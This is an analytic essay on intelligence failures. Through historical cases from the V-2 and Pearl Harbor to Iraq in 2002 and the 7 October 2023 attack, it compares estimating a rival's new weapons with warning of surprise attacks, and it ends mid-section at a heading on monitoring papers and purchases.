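The British could have found the mistake about fuel sooner. One prisoner said that the rocket burned alcohol, though officials had no particular reason to believe him over the others. Crow himself had watched two demonstrations of a British engine, built by the Shell engineer Isaac Lubbock, that burned aviation petrol in liquid oxygen. The first paper on the rocket to reach the chiefs of staff, in April 1943, gave figures that apparently assumed a solid propellant but did not state the assumption. If it had, someone might have asked whether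 anybody in Britain had tried a liquid one.

In an August 1943 report, published by the National Archives as *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, Sandys allowed that a range of 200 miles was possible if the Germans had a new, very high-energy fuel. The more important innovation was a pump. Lubbock visited the United States that summer and learned how engineers there pumped liquid propellants into the combustion chamber. With a pump, only the chamber and its feed have to withstand high pressure, so the fuel tanks can be thin and light. Within days of his return, he had sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket that matched the dimensions in the photographs. All but Crow on an eleven-member committee then agreed that a single-stage rocket of that size could carry between one and five tons for 200 miles.

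Even this did not settle the dispute. In October Cherwell still predicted that the rocket would prove "a mare's nest". Other experts, still assuming a 60-ton rocket, insisted that it would need a giant mortar or an extra stage to launch it, and the search for mortars in northern France wasted a great deal of effort. In July 1944 the home secretary, Herbert Morrison, urged the cabinet to start evacuating a million people from London.

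Analysts finally corrected the estimate using physical evidence. Documents and prisoners captured in France showed that the warhead weighed about one ton. A stray V-2 had come down in Sweden, and British engineers pieced together two tonnes of its wreckage. They inferred from the generous clearances in one of the pumps that it had handled liquid oxygen. On 7 September Sandys announced that the battle of London was over, because Allied troops had overrun the launching sites in France. The first V-2 hit London the next evening, fired from a mobile launcher in The Hague.

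### Sagger and SA-6 missiles in October 1973

The Israelis had much less trouble identifying the weapons that hurt them in 1973. They knew that Egypt had the Sagger, a wire-guided anti-tank missile that a soldier could carry in a case and steer with a joystick to a target up to three kilometres away. Arab crews had fired a few at Israeli tanks before the war. The Israelis also knew that Egypt and Syria had the SA-6, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile carried on tracked vehicles.

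The Israelis had not worked out what would happen if their tanks charged a large number of Sagger anti-tank missiles. In 1967 Israeli tanks had broken through Egyptian lines with little help from infantry, and the army afterwards spent heavily on tanks and relied on aircraft to do much of the work of artillery. Egypt's chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, planned for this by taking anti-tank weapons from units in the rear and giving them to the infantry who would cross the Suez Canal first. On 6 October 1973 Israeli tanks drove towards the crossing points in small groups and met Saggers at long range and rocket-propelled grenades at short range. By the next morning the division defending the canal had lost more than half of its roughly 290 tanks.

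Even an accurate estimate of a single missile's capability would not have predicted this. If each missile has a one-in-four chance of knocking out a tank, a tank that faces one missile survives three times out of four, but a tank that faces ten survives only about one time in eighteen. Each missile's accuracy also depended on what the Israelis did. A Sagger operator had to keep the tank in his sights until the missile arrived, which could take more than twenty seconds, and shellfire or machine-gun fire could easily spoil his aim. He had a much better chance against tanks that attacked without infantry or artillery.

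Israeli aircraft could do little to help, largely because of the SA-6 and the other air defences around it. Part of this surprise was technical, since Israel had jammers for older Soviet missiles but no effective way to jam the SA-6's radar. The rest came from how the Arab armies combined their weapons. A pilot who dived to avoid the missiles came within range of radar-guided guns. The SA-6 was also mobile. On 7 October the Israeli air force attacked the Syrian batteries using outdated information about their positions, and lost six aircraft while destroying one battery. Israel lost about a hundred aircraft over the whole war, roughly a quarter of its combat force.

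The effect of these missiles depended heavily on how the Egyptians used them. On 14 October Egyptian tanks left the cover of their missile defences to attack deeper into Sinai, and Egypt lost about 250 of them in a day. It had much the same weapons as on 6 October, but now its own tanks were advancing over open ground.

The Sagger accounts for only part of Israel's tank losses in the first days. Historians disagree about how many tanks it destroyed, but grenades and tank guns certainly destroyed many. Israel had also started to mobilise only on the morning of the attack, so most of the infantry and artillery that might have protected the tanks had not yet arrived. Either a better estimate of the missile or another day's warning would have saved some tanks.

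### Iraq in 2002

American intelligence made the opposite error about Iraq. In October 2002 the agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement for the president and Congress, after about three weeks of work. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it probably had at least 100 tons of chemical agents, and possibly as many as 500. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the team sent to search for the weapons, found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles. It concluded that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons.

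The analysts had good reasons to be suspicious. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than American intelligence had thought. Iraq then hid its biological weapons programme from the inspectors until 1995. It also destroyed weapons without keeping proper records, so it could not prove they were gone. United Nations inspectors left in December 1998, and little reliable evidence came out of the country afterwards. The agencies took this shortage as a sign of how well Iraq concealed its work. They wrote that "we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" because of Iraqi deception.

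Bayes' rule limits this kind of reasoning. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that a country has hidden weapons, and that a search would miss them six times out of ten if they were there. One search that finds nothing should lower her estimate to about 71%, and five independent searches that find nothing should lower it to about 24%. If she thinks the country's hiding places are perfect, no search will change her estimate. But an empty search can't reasonably make her more confident, because if finding weapons would raise her estimate, failing to find them has to lower it, at least slightly.

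In October 2002 there had been no inspections for almost four years, so the agencies had little evidence from unsuccessful searches. Their failure to revise the estimate after inspectors returned in late November is harder to defend. The inspectors made several hundred visits before the invasion, including some to sites that American intelligence had suggested, and found no stockpiles.

The estimate also relied on some positive evidence, most of it bad. Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew much more about centrifuges, thought the tubes were for artillery rockets, and they were right. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American analysts relied heavily on him, though they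 could not question him themselves, and he later admitted he had invented the story.

A presidential commission reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It thought analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no such weapons, rather than proof that it did. The commission found no sign that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, though critics reply that every analyst knew what the White House believed.

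The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that better analysis would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. That seems right. A careful analyst in October 2002 could reasonably have thought that Iraq probably had some chemical weapons, but not with the confidence the agencies expressed. A government deciding whether to invade needs to know how certain such a conclusion is.

### Hiding strength and feigning it

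Saddam Hussein had a reason to leave it unclear whether Iraq had disarmed. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had feared Iran more than the United States and had not wanted the Iranians to learn how weak Iraq was. If that is true, he was feigning strength to Iran while trying to persuade the United States that he had disarmed.

In *A Military Deception Primer*, Katoch, like Handel, distinguishes hiding strength from feigning it, and notes that a state can exaggerate either the quality or the number of its weapons. Between the world wars, Germany both hid the strength of its air force and exaggerated the quality and number of its aircraft. Gordon's *Long Term Deception* (2018) traces this effort from 1919, when the Treaty of Versailles banned German military aircraft, to the outbreak of war.

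For the first sixteen years the Germans mostly hid what they had. The aircraft manufacturer Anthony Fokker smuggled 120 fighters and 400 engines into Holland by train, and left a few airframes behind for Allied inspectors to find. A secret agreement of 1922 gave Germany an airfield at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, where it could test military aircraft and train pilots. German officers nominally left the army before going there, and aircraft flew in disguised as mail planes. At home, the state airline and several "advertising squadrons" employed military pilots. Allied inspectors carried out over 800 inspections in one six-week period in 1924, but they could not go to Lipetsk. The inspectors stated in their final report that Germany had never intended to disarm, but the British and French governments largely ignored the report.

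In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and claimed that it was superior to Britain's. It was not, so the Germans staged displays to make it look stronger. They flew large formations over crowds and foreign observers, including fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons and transport planes repainted to look like new bombers. At air shows they showed a hand-built Dornier bomber that could outrun several foreign fighters, but the production model had smaller engines and was considerably slower. They also invited the American aviator Charles Lindbergh to tour factories and fly their aircraft. He told Allied officials that Germany was too strong to fight, and Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, took that assessment to the Munich conference of 1938.

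After years of accepting estimates of German air strength that were too low, British officials came to accept estimates that were too high within a few months. Both times they judged the whole air force from the part the Germans chose to show them. The aircraft at the air shows were real, but an observer could have measured the Dornier's speed perfectly and still been wrong about the bombers that German squadrons would fly.

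The Germans still hid some things while exaggerating others. In 1936 the published military budget was about 340 million reichsmarks, but the secret one was more than three billion. A spy who obtained the real figure would have learned that Germany was rearming much faster than it admitted, and might then have found the air displays even more convincing.

It is hard to know how much the deception achieved. Gordon writes only that inflated estimates may have made British leaders reluctant to use force. Chamberlain had other reasons to avoid war in 1938, including Britain's unfinished rearmament and a public that badly wanted peace. He might well have made the same agreement with accurate figures.

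### Sputnik

Earlier in the year that the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, American analysts had correctly estimated that it could put a satellite into orbit in 1957. Soviet officials had also announced their plans publicly. In 1955, a policy paper for President Eisenhower's National Security Council had warned that the first country to launch a satellite would gain prestige. But Eisenhower did not think it urgent to be first, and five days after the launch on 4 October 1957, he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". This was a reasonable military judgement of an 84-kilogram ball with a radio transmitter, and he already knew that the Soviets were building long-range rockets. But he misjudged how the public would react. Many Americans took Sputnik as proof that their country had fallen behind, and Eisenhower could not have learned how strongly they would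 feel from estimates of launch dates and payloads.

### Four Russian weapons in Ukraine

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often estimates go wrong, because people remember them for having gone wrong. Tracy's study of Russian weapons partly avoids this problem because he started from a class of weapon, namely missiles and guided bombs that can accurately deliver a large explosive from about a hundred kilometres or more. For each of the four weapons he studied, he compared what officials, analysts and scholars had said about it beforehand with how it performed and with what they said later.

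| Weapon | What observers expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal, a hypersonic missile launched from aircraft | Too fast for any defence | Ukraine first intercepted one in May 2023, and has reportedly succeeded in about a quarter of attempts |
| Tsirkon, a hypersonic cruise missile | Harder to stop than the Kinzhal | Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third by the end of 2024 |
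| Oreshnik, a medium- or intermediate-range ballistic missile | Very little, since few people anticipated its use | Reportedly limited damage in a strike on Dnipro in November 2024 |
| UMPK, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into glide bombs | An old-fashioned weapon and a sign of Russian shortages | Very hard to intercept, and a major help to Russian advances |

A hypersonic missile flies at more than five times the speed of sound and, unlike an ordinary ballistic missile, relies on lift from the air for much of its flight. Before the war in Ukraine, many Western officials and journalists thought these missiles would transform warfare. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said that "there is no defense against hypersonic". Ukraine made its early interceptions of Russia's Kinzhal missile with a type of American Patriot interceptor that entered service in the late 1990s.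 Many commentators then decided that the Kinzhal had never been a true hypersonic weapon, but they kept their high expectations for another Russian missile, the Tsirkon, until Russia used it as well.

The UMPK is a cheap kit of wings and satellite guidance that Russia fits to bombs from its old stockpiles. An aircraft can release the bomb about 70 kilometres from the target, beyond the reach of many Ukrainian air defences. The bomb gives off little heat because it has no engine, and its small size makes it hard to detect on radar. Russia ordered more than 70,000 of the kits for 2025. Glide bombs date from the Second World War, but few writers on future warfare had given them much attention.

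The Oreshnik was a different kind of surprise. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1987 to give up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the treaty lasted until 2019. As a result, observers had few expectations that the missile could contradict. When Russia fired it, Ukrainian officials first called it an intercontinental missile, and some early reports called it hypersonic. Most Western officials were soon describing it as a new version of an old technology.

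The two hypersonic missiles therefore did worse than observers had predicted, and the glide bomb did much better. An intelligence service could not have corrected these errors by assuming that every new Russian weapon was somewhat better than it looked, because that would have made its estimates of the Kinzhal and Tsirkon less accurate. Tracy advises analysts to ask how a weapon would perform in war as it is fought today. This might have helped with the glide bomb, since an analyst could have compared its range with that of Ukraine's air defences near the front.

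The hypersonic missiles disappointed people mainly because expectations were so extreme. A missile that gets past a Patriot battery about three times out of four is still very dangerous. The interception rates come from wartime reports, which outsiders have trouble checking. They also don't show that the Tsirkon is easier to stop than the Kinzhal, because Russia may have fired the two at different targets with different defences.

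Four weapons from one war can't show how often such misjudgements happen or whether overestimates are more common than underestimates. Tracy also studied mostly public statements, in which officials may exaggerate a threat to get money for defences or play it down to reassure allies. Secret estimates of the same weapons may have been better or worse. He left out small drones because they carry much less explosive, but a footnote cites their spread as a recent case in which analysts failed to anticipate an effective technology. Including them would have given him a second underestimated weapon, probably more important than any of the four.

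## Whether the two problems fail in different ways

There are six reasons to think that estimating a rival's weapons is a different problem from warning of its attacks, and all six seem to favor the weapons analyst. If these reasons hold, governments should find technological surprise much easier to avoid than surprise attack.

| | Warning of an attack | Estimate of a new weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Days or weeks | Usually years |
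| Whether the adversary can reverse course at will | Yes, with one order | Only slowly, because plants and skills take years to replace |
| Whether outside facts constrain the answer | Loosely | Tightly, through physics, materials and industry |
| Whether evidence accumulates | Poorly, because reports go out of date | Well, if the observations are independent |
| Cost of a false alarm | Mobilisation, lost credibility, perhaps war | Mostly money for research and countermeasures |
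| Whether knowing intentions helps | It is essential | Much less |

### The case for a difference

A rival usually takes years to develop a weapon, so analysts can check a doubtful report before anyone has to act on it. They can send an agent back for samples, or ask their own engineers to build the device and see whether it works. An analyst who sees troops moving towards a border may have only a week, and she can't run an experiment to find out whether a foreign leader is bluffing.

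Evidence about a decision to attack also goes out of date, because the attacker can cancel. Suppose an informant makes analysts 90% sure that a leader has decided to attack, but each week he has a one-in-five chance of dropping the idea. After four weeks without news, they should be only about 37% sure that the decision still stands (0.9 × 0.8⁴). By contrast, a reactor they find this year will almost certainly still be there next year. The government could close it, but would then need years to replace it.

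Physics and industrial capacity limit what a rival can build much more than they limit its decision to attack. An army can't invade without trucks and fuel, but a government that is only bluffing will assemble them too.

False alarms about weapons seem less harmful than mobilising for nothing. If a country studies a countermeasure to a weapon that never appears, it loses some research money, but its engineers may still learn something useful.

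Meir Finkel makes the boldest of the six claims, that technological and doctrinal surprise depends least on identifying the enemy's intentions. In *Prediction and Intelligence* he says that Egypt's use of anti-tank missiles in 1973 and Israel's air strike of 1967 surprised their victims almost entirely because of what the enemy could do. He still thinks such surprises are quite likely.

### When four observations count as one

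Extra years are most useful if each one brings new evidence. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret weapons programme, and once a year they observe something that is three times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. If the observations are independent, each one triples the odds that the programme exists.

| Observations so far | Odds that the programme exists | Belief |
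|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Four | 81 to 9 | 90% |

After four years the analysts are nearly certain, although no single observation would have convinced them.

Now suppose that all four observations are orders for the same pure chemical, and that the analysts assume the country has no large civilian use for it. If a glass factory is buying the chemical, it will order again every year. Say there is a 30% chance that a country without a weapons programme has such a factory, and a 90% chance that a country with a programme orders the chemical every year. The four orders together are then still only three times as likely if the programme exists. The analysts should be 25% sure that it does, or slightly more if the repeated orders rule out a one-off purchase, but they will report 90% if they multiply the odds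 by three for each order.

Two observations of different kinds, such as one order and one intercepted letter, would justify a belief of 50%, twice what the four orders justify. So time helps only when it brings independent evidence. It often doesn't, because an intelligence service that has found one productive source tends to keep using it. In both 1948 and 1949, American analysts gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, but they relied on much the same assumptions each time, so the second estimate hardly confirmed the first.

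### The case against

The same habits of mind lead to mistakes in both kinds of judgement. Mirror-imaging misled the British scientists who assumed the V-2 used solid fuel because their own rockets did. It probably also misled many of the experts who thought the consequences of invading Ukraine would deter Putin because they would have been deterred themselves. Fixed beliefs can also mislead analysts in both. In 1973, Israeli intelligence was so sure Egypt did not intend to attack that it explained away Egypt's preparations. American intelligence explained away the lack of evidence for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq because it was already convinced they existed.

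Deceivers exploit their victim's existing beliefs in the same way whether they are hiding a weapon or an attack. Finkel cites Richards Heuer, a writer on the psychology of intelligence analysis, who thought that a deceiver "holds most of the cards" as long as he reinforces what the victim already believes.

Estimates of what a rival can build also include a guess about how hard it will try. Suppose a missile needs 6,000 engineer-years of work. A government that assigns 1,000 engineers will have it in six years, and one that assigns 2,000 might have it in three. An analyst who understands the missile perfectly could still get the completion date wrong by three years if she misjudges how much priority the government gives it.

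How hard a rival tries may depend on what one's own country does. Finkel quotes Yehezkel Dror as saying that military planners often assume the enemy's plans will stay the same while the planners change their own. Finkel also quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling on the Soviet-American arms race. Schelling thought the Soviets should have realised in 1957 that the forces they would need in the mid-1960s would depend partly on their own weapons and boasts of the late 1950s, because the Americans would respond to both. An analyst looking eight years ahead therefore has to predict decisions that neither government has made.

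Finkel's examples avoid this difficulty because they concern weapons the enemy already had. Even in those cases, knowing the enemy's intentions could have helped. If Egypt had known that Israel meant to strike on the morning of 5 June 1967, it could have put fighters in the air and dispersed its other aircraft, whatever it thought of Israeli pilots.

But many surprise attacks succeeded partly because the victim misjudged what the attacker could do. At Pearl Harbor and on the Gaza border, the victims had considered roughly the right kind of attack and judged it impractical.

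### The torpedoes at Pearl Harbor

American naval officers were worrying about an attack on Pearl Harbor a year before it came. In November 1940 British aircraft torpedoed Italian battleships in Taranto harbour. *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the report of the congressional inquiry, quotes a letter of 22 November from Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations. He said his concern for the fleet, "already great, has become even greater", and that the ships at Pearl Harbor were by far the most profitable target for a sudden attack in Hawaiian waters.

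Pearl Harbor's shallow water seemed to protect the ships. A torpedo dropped from an aircraft plunges deep before it rises to its running depth, and in shallow water it can bury itself in the mud. In a letter of 15 February 1941, reproduced as the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), Stark told the fleet's new commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, to assume that torpedo planes needed at least 75 feet of water. The harbour was about 45 feet deep, so Stark saw less need for anti-torpedo nets there.

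Nets were also expensive and slow to lay, and their anchors took up about 200 yards of a crowded harbour that ships might have to leave in a hurry. In his reply of 12 March, *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks, Pearl Harbor* (1941), Kimmel recommended that the navy supply no nets until it had developed a light one.

The 75-foot figure described the torpedoes that American officers knew about. The fleet's staff had no intelligence on how deep Japanese torpedoes dived. Assuming that Japanese torpedoes had the same limits as American ones was mirror-imaging, and Admiral James Richardson, who commanded the fleet before Kimmel and had also rejected nets, later admitted that it was wrong.

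Stark's own letter contained a hint that the figure was too high. He wrote that the French had put double nets round the battleship Richelieu at Dakar, and that the water there was very shallow. British aircraft had attacked her there with torpedoes in July 1940, dropping them where the charted depth was only about 42 feet.

In June the navy withdrew the 75-foot minimum. Stark's deputy, Royal Ingersoll, explained why in the letter that forms the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941). He wrote that some American and British torpedoes now made initial dives of considerably less than 75 feet, so no depth could guarantee a ship's safety. But he added that an attack was much more likely in water at least ten fathoms (60 feet) deep. An officer in Hawaii could have read this as a warning or as reassurance.

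Japanese engineers had started on the problem in 1939, after torpedoes stuck in the mud during an exercise. According to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum (2015), they solved it slowly. In the summer of 1941, pilots were practising at such low speeds that they had to fly with their wheels down, but their torpedoes still sank to about 66 feet, twice the allowable depth.

The main difficulty was that torpedoes rolled as they fell. A torpedo has rudders that can lift its nose as soon as it enters the water, but if it has rolled onto its side, they turn it off course instead. The Japanese used a gyroscope to move two small fins that kept the torpedo upright in the air. Wooden covers gave the fins thirty times their normal area during the fall and broke off when the torpedo hit the water. The museum can't establish whether the whole device was new in 1941 or only the covers.

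By early November, most of the test torpedoes stayed within ten metres (33 feet) of the surface. In a last trial, three crews dropped one torpedo each, and one stuck in the mud. The carrier Akagi brought the final batch to the fleet on 24 November, two days before the fleet sailed for Hawaii.

An American spy could not have reported this capability in the spring of 1941, because it did not yet exist. The Americans were right about the depth of the harbour, but how deep a torpedo plunged was an engineering problem, and the shallow water gave the Japanese a reason to solve it. American investigators misunderstood the torpedo even after recovering pieces of it. They credited its large wooden tail fins, which dated from about 1937.

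A correct estimate of the torpedo would not by itself have prevented the attack. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Japanese planners meant to go ahead even if the torpedoes didn't work, and they armed many of their aircraft with bombs instead. A bomb destroyed the battleship Arizona. But torpedoes sank the Oklahoma and the West Virginia, and nets might have saved both ships.

The Americans also misjudged Japanese intentions. They expected Japan to go to war soon, but mainly in Southeast Asia. Their low opinion of Japanese skill made an attack on Hawaii harder to imagine. Wallin (1968), who had been on the staff of the admiral commanding the fleet's battleships, remarked in *Pearl Harbor* that the attack's efficiency was almost unbelievable to people who "habitually underestimated the capabilities of the Japanese".

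### The attack of 7 October 2023

The New York Times revealed in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had held the Hamas plan for more than a year before the attack. Israeli officials called the roughly forty-page document Jericho Wall. The Conversation's *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses* lists its main elements: a rocket barrage, drones to disable the cameras and automated guns on the border, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Hamas did all of these things. ABC 17 News' *What did Israel know about Hamas' October 7 attack?* notes that the plan gave no date.

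Many outlets have repeated these details, but most relied on the Times, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The Israeli officers who assessed the Hamas attack plan could not tell whether the group had adopted it, according to Mind.ua's *Israel knew of Hamas attack plan a year before attack*. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, reported that Hamas had spent a day rehearsing an attack very similar to the plan. Middle East Eye's *Israel obtained Hamas attack plan over a year ago, says report* adds that the trainees practised shooting down an Israeli aircraft, capturing a kibbutz and a military training base, and killing the cadets. An officer in the division that guarded the Gaza border praised her analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative", and she replied that the plan was meant to start a war.

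Soldiers who monitored the border also reported that Hamas was studying the fence and practising how to break through it. Senior officers treated this as ordinary terrorist activity. Hamas encouraged this view by saying, on lines it knew Israel had tapped, that it had decided not to fight, while couriers carried messages about the real attack.

By Wirtz's account, about 4,000 attackers took part. The Israeli units on the border were at half strength because of a Jewish holiday. Hamas killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. Its most ambitious aim was to seize a corridor to the West Bank, and its men got about halfway there.

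Israeli officials were wrong about both capability and intention. The Week's *Israel reportedly had actual Hamas attack plan a year before Oct. 7* reports that they thought the plan too difficult for Hamas and inconsistent with their view that Hamas did not want a war. Each belief gave them a reason not to question the other. If Hamas was too weak to carry out the plan, they could discount its exercises as evidence of intent, and if it did not want a war, they had no need to study its capabilities closely. The belief that Hamas did not want a war may have involved some mirror-imaging. An anonymous reviewer of Wirtz's article suggested that Israeli analysts expected Hamas, now that it governed Gaza, to care more about the economy than about fighting.

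The error about capability seems more important, because it persisted despite unusually direct evidence of intention. Israel had obtained Hamas's plan and watched it rehearse. This was another instance of Handel's risk paradox. Officials could count every fighter and motorcycle correctly and still underestimate Hamas because, Wirtz argues, they considered only how it would fare against an alert Israeli army. He quotes Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser: "the army does not prepare itself for things it thinks are impossible."

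The warnings should also have accumulated, because the document, the exercise and the activity at the fence were fairly independent observations. If each had been three times as likely before a real attack as otherwise, together they would have raised the estimated probability of an attack from 10% to 75%. But the officers believed that Hamas was only daydreaming and would have expected it to write and rehearse plans anyway, so none of the three observations would have seemed like strong evidence to them.

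### How much of the difference remains

The two problems differ most clearly in whether physical facts can rule out a threat. An analyst can rule out a plutonium bomb if a country has no plutonium, but nobody can rule out a decision to attack with the same confidence. The analyst still has to be sure that the limit she relies on is set by nature and not by existing equipment. Before Pearl Harbor, the U.S. Navy assumed that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water, but that was true only of particular torpedoes.

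A government also can't reverse a large weapons programme as easily as it can call off an attack. This is of limited help to analysts, because they may stop checking whether the programme still exists. Iraq secretly destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991, and American intelligence still hadn't noticed in 2003.

The difference in time is a matter of degree. Russia's build-up around Ukraine gave the Americans months of warning, whereas the Japanese torpedo had worked reliably for only about a month before the attack on Pearl Harbor. New reactors and missiles take years to develop, but engineers can often modify an existing weapon in a few months.

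How well evidence accumulates depends on how long the adversary keeps to one plan. Governments often pursue a weapon for a decade, which gives analysts more chances to observe it. But Hamas kept to its plan for at least a year, so evidence of its attack could also have accumulated. In both problems, many observations can be no more informative than one if their interpretation rests on the same assumption.

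The claim that false alarms about weapons do little harm is the weakest of the six points. The belief that Iraq had forbidden weapons helped to start a war. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its bombers and then its missiles, and the United States spent heavily to catch up with forces that were much smaller than it feared. The two kinds of false alarm still differ in how quickly people discover the mistake. If an attack doesn't come on the predicted day, everyone knows by the next morning, and the analyst loses credibility. A false alarm about a weapon may last for years, which does less damage to her reputation but means that nobody corrects her.

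Finkel's claim about intentions is largely right about a weapon that an enemy already has and is ready to use. It becomes less accurate the further ahead the analyst looks, because more depends on what the rival's government will decide to fund. In the last weeks before a battle, she might do quite well by studying only the weapons, but to forecast ten years ahead she needs to know what the rival fears and wants.

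For the purposes of warning, doctrinal surprise is closer to surprise attack, although Finkel groups it with technological surprise. A general can reassign his missiles or change his tactics in a few weeks, without building a factory, and can later reverse the change. An analyst can't use physics to predict which tactics the general will choose.

### Whether technological surprise is inevitable

Betts's argument that some surprise attacks will always succeed applies only partly to technological surprise. It depends heavily on the attacker's freedom to decide late, postpone, and strike when the victim is unready. A country building its first reactor has much less of this freedom. Analysts who already know which weapon they are looking for, as the Americans did with the Soviet atomic bomb, have a fair chance of improving their estimate every year.

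Analysts are much less likely to avoid every technological surprise. Suppose a rival might develop any of 100 weapons, and each has a 3% chance of surprising the defender in the next ten years. Each surprise is improbable, but the defender should expect about three of them. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The strategist Colin Gray was more optimistic about new technology. In *Transformation and Strategic Surprise* (2005), he considered technological surprise improbable but thought it nearly certain that someone would use widely available technologies in surprising ways. His first claim is too strong unless he meant one particular weapon. The second seems right, and Betts's argument applies best to it. A new use for an old weapon needs little time or industry, and an enemy can keep it secret until the day of the attack. The Hamas attackers,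 for example, crossed into Israel on motorcycles and paragliders and knocked down parts of the fence with bulldozers.

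## What defenders do about each kind of surprise

The National Academies quote Handel's 1987 claim that strategic surprise had almost never been prevented, whereas technological surprise "can be averted" by good intelligence work. Their own committee concluded that a country can reduce the risk of technological surprise but not remove it. Still, specialists' advice roughly follows Handel's distinction. Those who study attacks mostly recommend being able to survive one that comes without warning, while those who study weapons put more effort into finding them early.

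### Forces that can survive a surprise attack

Betts was mainly concerned with defending Western Europe against the Soviet Union. A country can insure itself against surprise by keeping more forces than it needs, as he thought Moscow had done. A country without that surplus has to make sure it can use the forces it has when an attack comes.

Egypt lost most of its air force on the ground in June 1967. It then built concrete shelters for its aircraft, and Israel destroyed few Egyptian aircraft on the ground in 1973. Shelters protect aircraft even if nobody believes the warning. But shelters, spare airfields and stocks of ammunition near the front cost money whether or not anyone attacks, and an invader can capture stocks that are too close to the border.

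Defence costs more when a country can no longer count on a long warning. The Forge, an Australian defence site, quotes the Australian government as saying it no longer has ten years of strategic warning time. A government that expects ten years' notice can keep a small force and plan to expand it, but one that expects a few months has to pay for ready units every year.

Nuclear forces that can survive an attack also make a false alarm less dangerous. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. In November 1979 someone mistakenly fed a training scenario into American warning computers, which showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Officers took several minutes to confirm that the warning was false. Leaders who expected to lose all their missiles if they waited would have been under great pressure to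 fire during those minutes.

### Graded alerts and the danger of provocation

Since Betts treated surprise as a matter of degree, it makes sense for governments to prepare by degrees too. They can cancel leave and disperse aircraft long before they call up the reserves. In the invented warning system described earlier, an alarm means a 3.5% chance of attack, or 39% if a second independent source agrees. Suppose an attack on an unready country does 1,000 units of damage.

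| | Partial alert | Full mobilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost each time | 5 | 60 |
| Damage prevented if the attack comes | 300 | 800 |
| Expected saving after one alarm | 10.5 | 28 |
| Expected saving after two alarms | 117 | 312 |

After one alarm, the partial alert is worth about twice its cost, but full mobilisation is worth less than half its cost. After two alarms, the government should mobilise fully. The system sounds about 26 alarms for every attack, so mobilising fully at each one would cost over 1,500 units per attack, more than the attack itself. Partial alerts would cost about 130 units.

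A government also has to be able to keep up the alert. Crews get tired, aircraft miss maintenance, and training stops, so a force that spends a month on high alert may be less ready at the end than at the beginning.

The calculation above assumes that the alert has no effect on the enemy. After one alarm, the partial alert brings a net gain of only 5.5 units. If it had a one-in-a-hundred chance of provoking a war that would not otherwise have happened, the expected damage from that war would be nearly 7 units, and the alert would do more harm than good. After two alarms, full mobilisation would be worthwhile even with a one-in-two chance of provoking a war. Fear of provocation is therefore a good reason for restraint only when the evidence of an attack is weak. Stalin was still acting on that fear in June 1941, when some three million German soldiers were on his border.

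An alert is most likely to provoke an enemy who fears an attack and believes in striking first. According to CNAS's *Russian Strategists Debate Preemption as Defense Against NATO Surprise Attack* (2018), one group of authoritative Russian strategists wanted a doctrine of attacking NATO once a NATO attack on Russia's vital interests seemed imminent. The Kremlin had apparently rejected the idea so far. But if its leaders came to accept it, they might mistake NATO reinforcements sent to the Baltic states in a crisis for the attack they were expecting. Shelters and anti-torpedo nets are safer precautions because they can't be used to invade a country. Dispersing bombers is more ambiguous, since a country might also do it before striking first.

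### Decisions agreed in advance

Leaders can save time by agreeing beforehand what they will do if particular events occur. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* recommends making a named official responsible for turning warnings into action and having decision-makers rehearse that step. Both are easy to arrange. The article also recommends reducing the political damage to leaders who act on a warning that proves false, which is much harder. A minister who calls up the reserves and then sees no attack will have to explain the expense, and he can't prove that the call-up deterred anyone.

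Agreeing on a response in advance makes it harder to reconsider. Germany's war plan in 1914 required an attack on France through Belgium even if the quarrel was with Russia, so when Russia mobilised, German leaders had no prepared response short of a general war. An enemy who learns what triggers the response can also exploit it, by provoking one expensive mobilisation after another or by keeping his preparations just below the threshold. A cabinet could limit these dangers by agreeing in advance only to cheap, easily reversed steps, and deciding at the time whether to mobilise fully.

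Even a good plan may assume that people can carry it out. War on the Rocks quotes Betts on how a sudden raid can "keep the victim reeling when his plans dictate he should be reacting".

### Monitoring papers, patents and purchases

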